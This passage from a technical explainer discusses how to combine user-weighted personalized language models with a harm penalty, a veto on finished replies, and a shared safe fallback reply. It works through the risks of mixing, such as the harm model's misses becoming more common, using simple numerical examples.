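A developer can also let users mix only the personal models and add the harm term afterwards:

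π(y|x) ∝ Π πᵢ(y|x)^(wᵢ) · exp(−λ·c(x,y)/β).

The user's weights then can't dilute or reverse the harm term, but the multiplier still has to be large enough for the mixed reward. If the blunt and gentle models keep their own multipliers, the outer multiplier has to supply the missing 2.7.

During generation, the harm model would have to score unfinished replies. A fragment such as "You can double the dose" may look harmful until the reply continues with "only if your doctor tells you to". In Chittepu and colleagues' comparison of token-level methods, a method that scored fragments with a reward model trained on complete replies did poorly. The best method trained a model to predict how the finished reply would score, and a harm model could be trained in the same way.

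Another way to stop users from setting the harmlessness weight is to let the system choose all the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the weights during generation to favor whichever objective has the lowest score. In a test with up to ten values, rights and duties as objectives, the method achieved a higher lowest score than equal weights did, and it was less than 4.5% slower than similar methods. But the lowest score fell as the number of objectives grew. If harmlessness were one of the objectives, its weight would rise only while it had the lowest score, and how often that happened would depend on the scales used to score the other objectives.

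### Checking the finished reply

A veto on finished replies works regardless of how the system combined the models. In the example, discarding harmful replies and drawing again leaves the blunt and gentle safe replies at 50% each, after an average of 2.7 draws. Redrawing only helps if the system chooses its replies with some randomness. If it always takes the most likely token, it will write the same harmful reply each time, so it needs a standard safe reply to fall back on.

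Mixing also magnifies the harm model's mistakes. Suppose the harm model misses one harmful wording in ten, so each model gives a missed wording 1% of the time before filtering. After filtering, missed wordings make up 1.1% of either model's replies but 14% of replies from an equal mixture of the two. An accuracy test on the separate models' replies would not reveal this, so the developer has to test the harm model on replies from mixtures, especially mixtures of models with conflicting tastes.

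The developer can reduce the risk before mixing by training every model to sometimes give the same safe reply, word for word. Suppose each model gives that reply at least 5% of the time and harmful replies at most 0.1% of the time. Harmful replies are then at most 1/50 as likely as the safe reply in every model. Mixing whole-reply log probabilities, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, multiplies powers of these ratios, so the mixture's ratio can't exceed 1/50 either. Its harm rate therefore stays below 2%, although users would sometimes get the safe reply when a better one was available.
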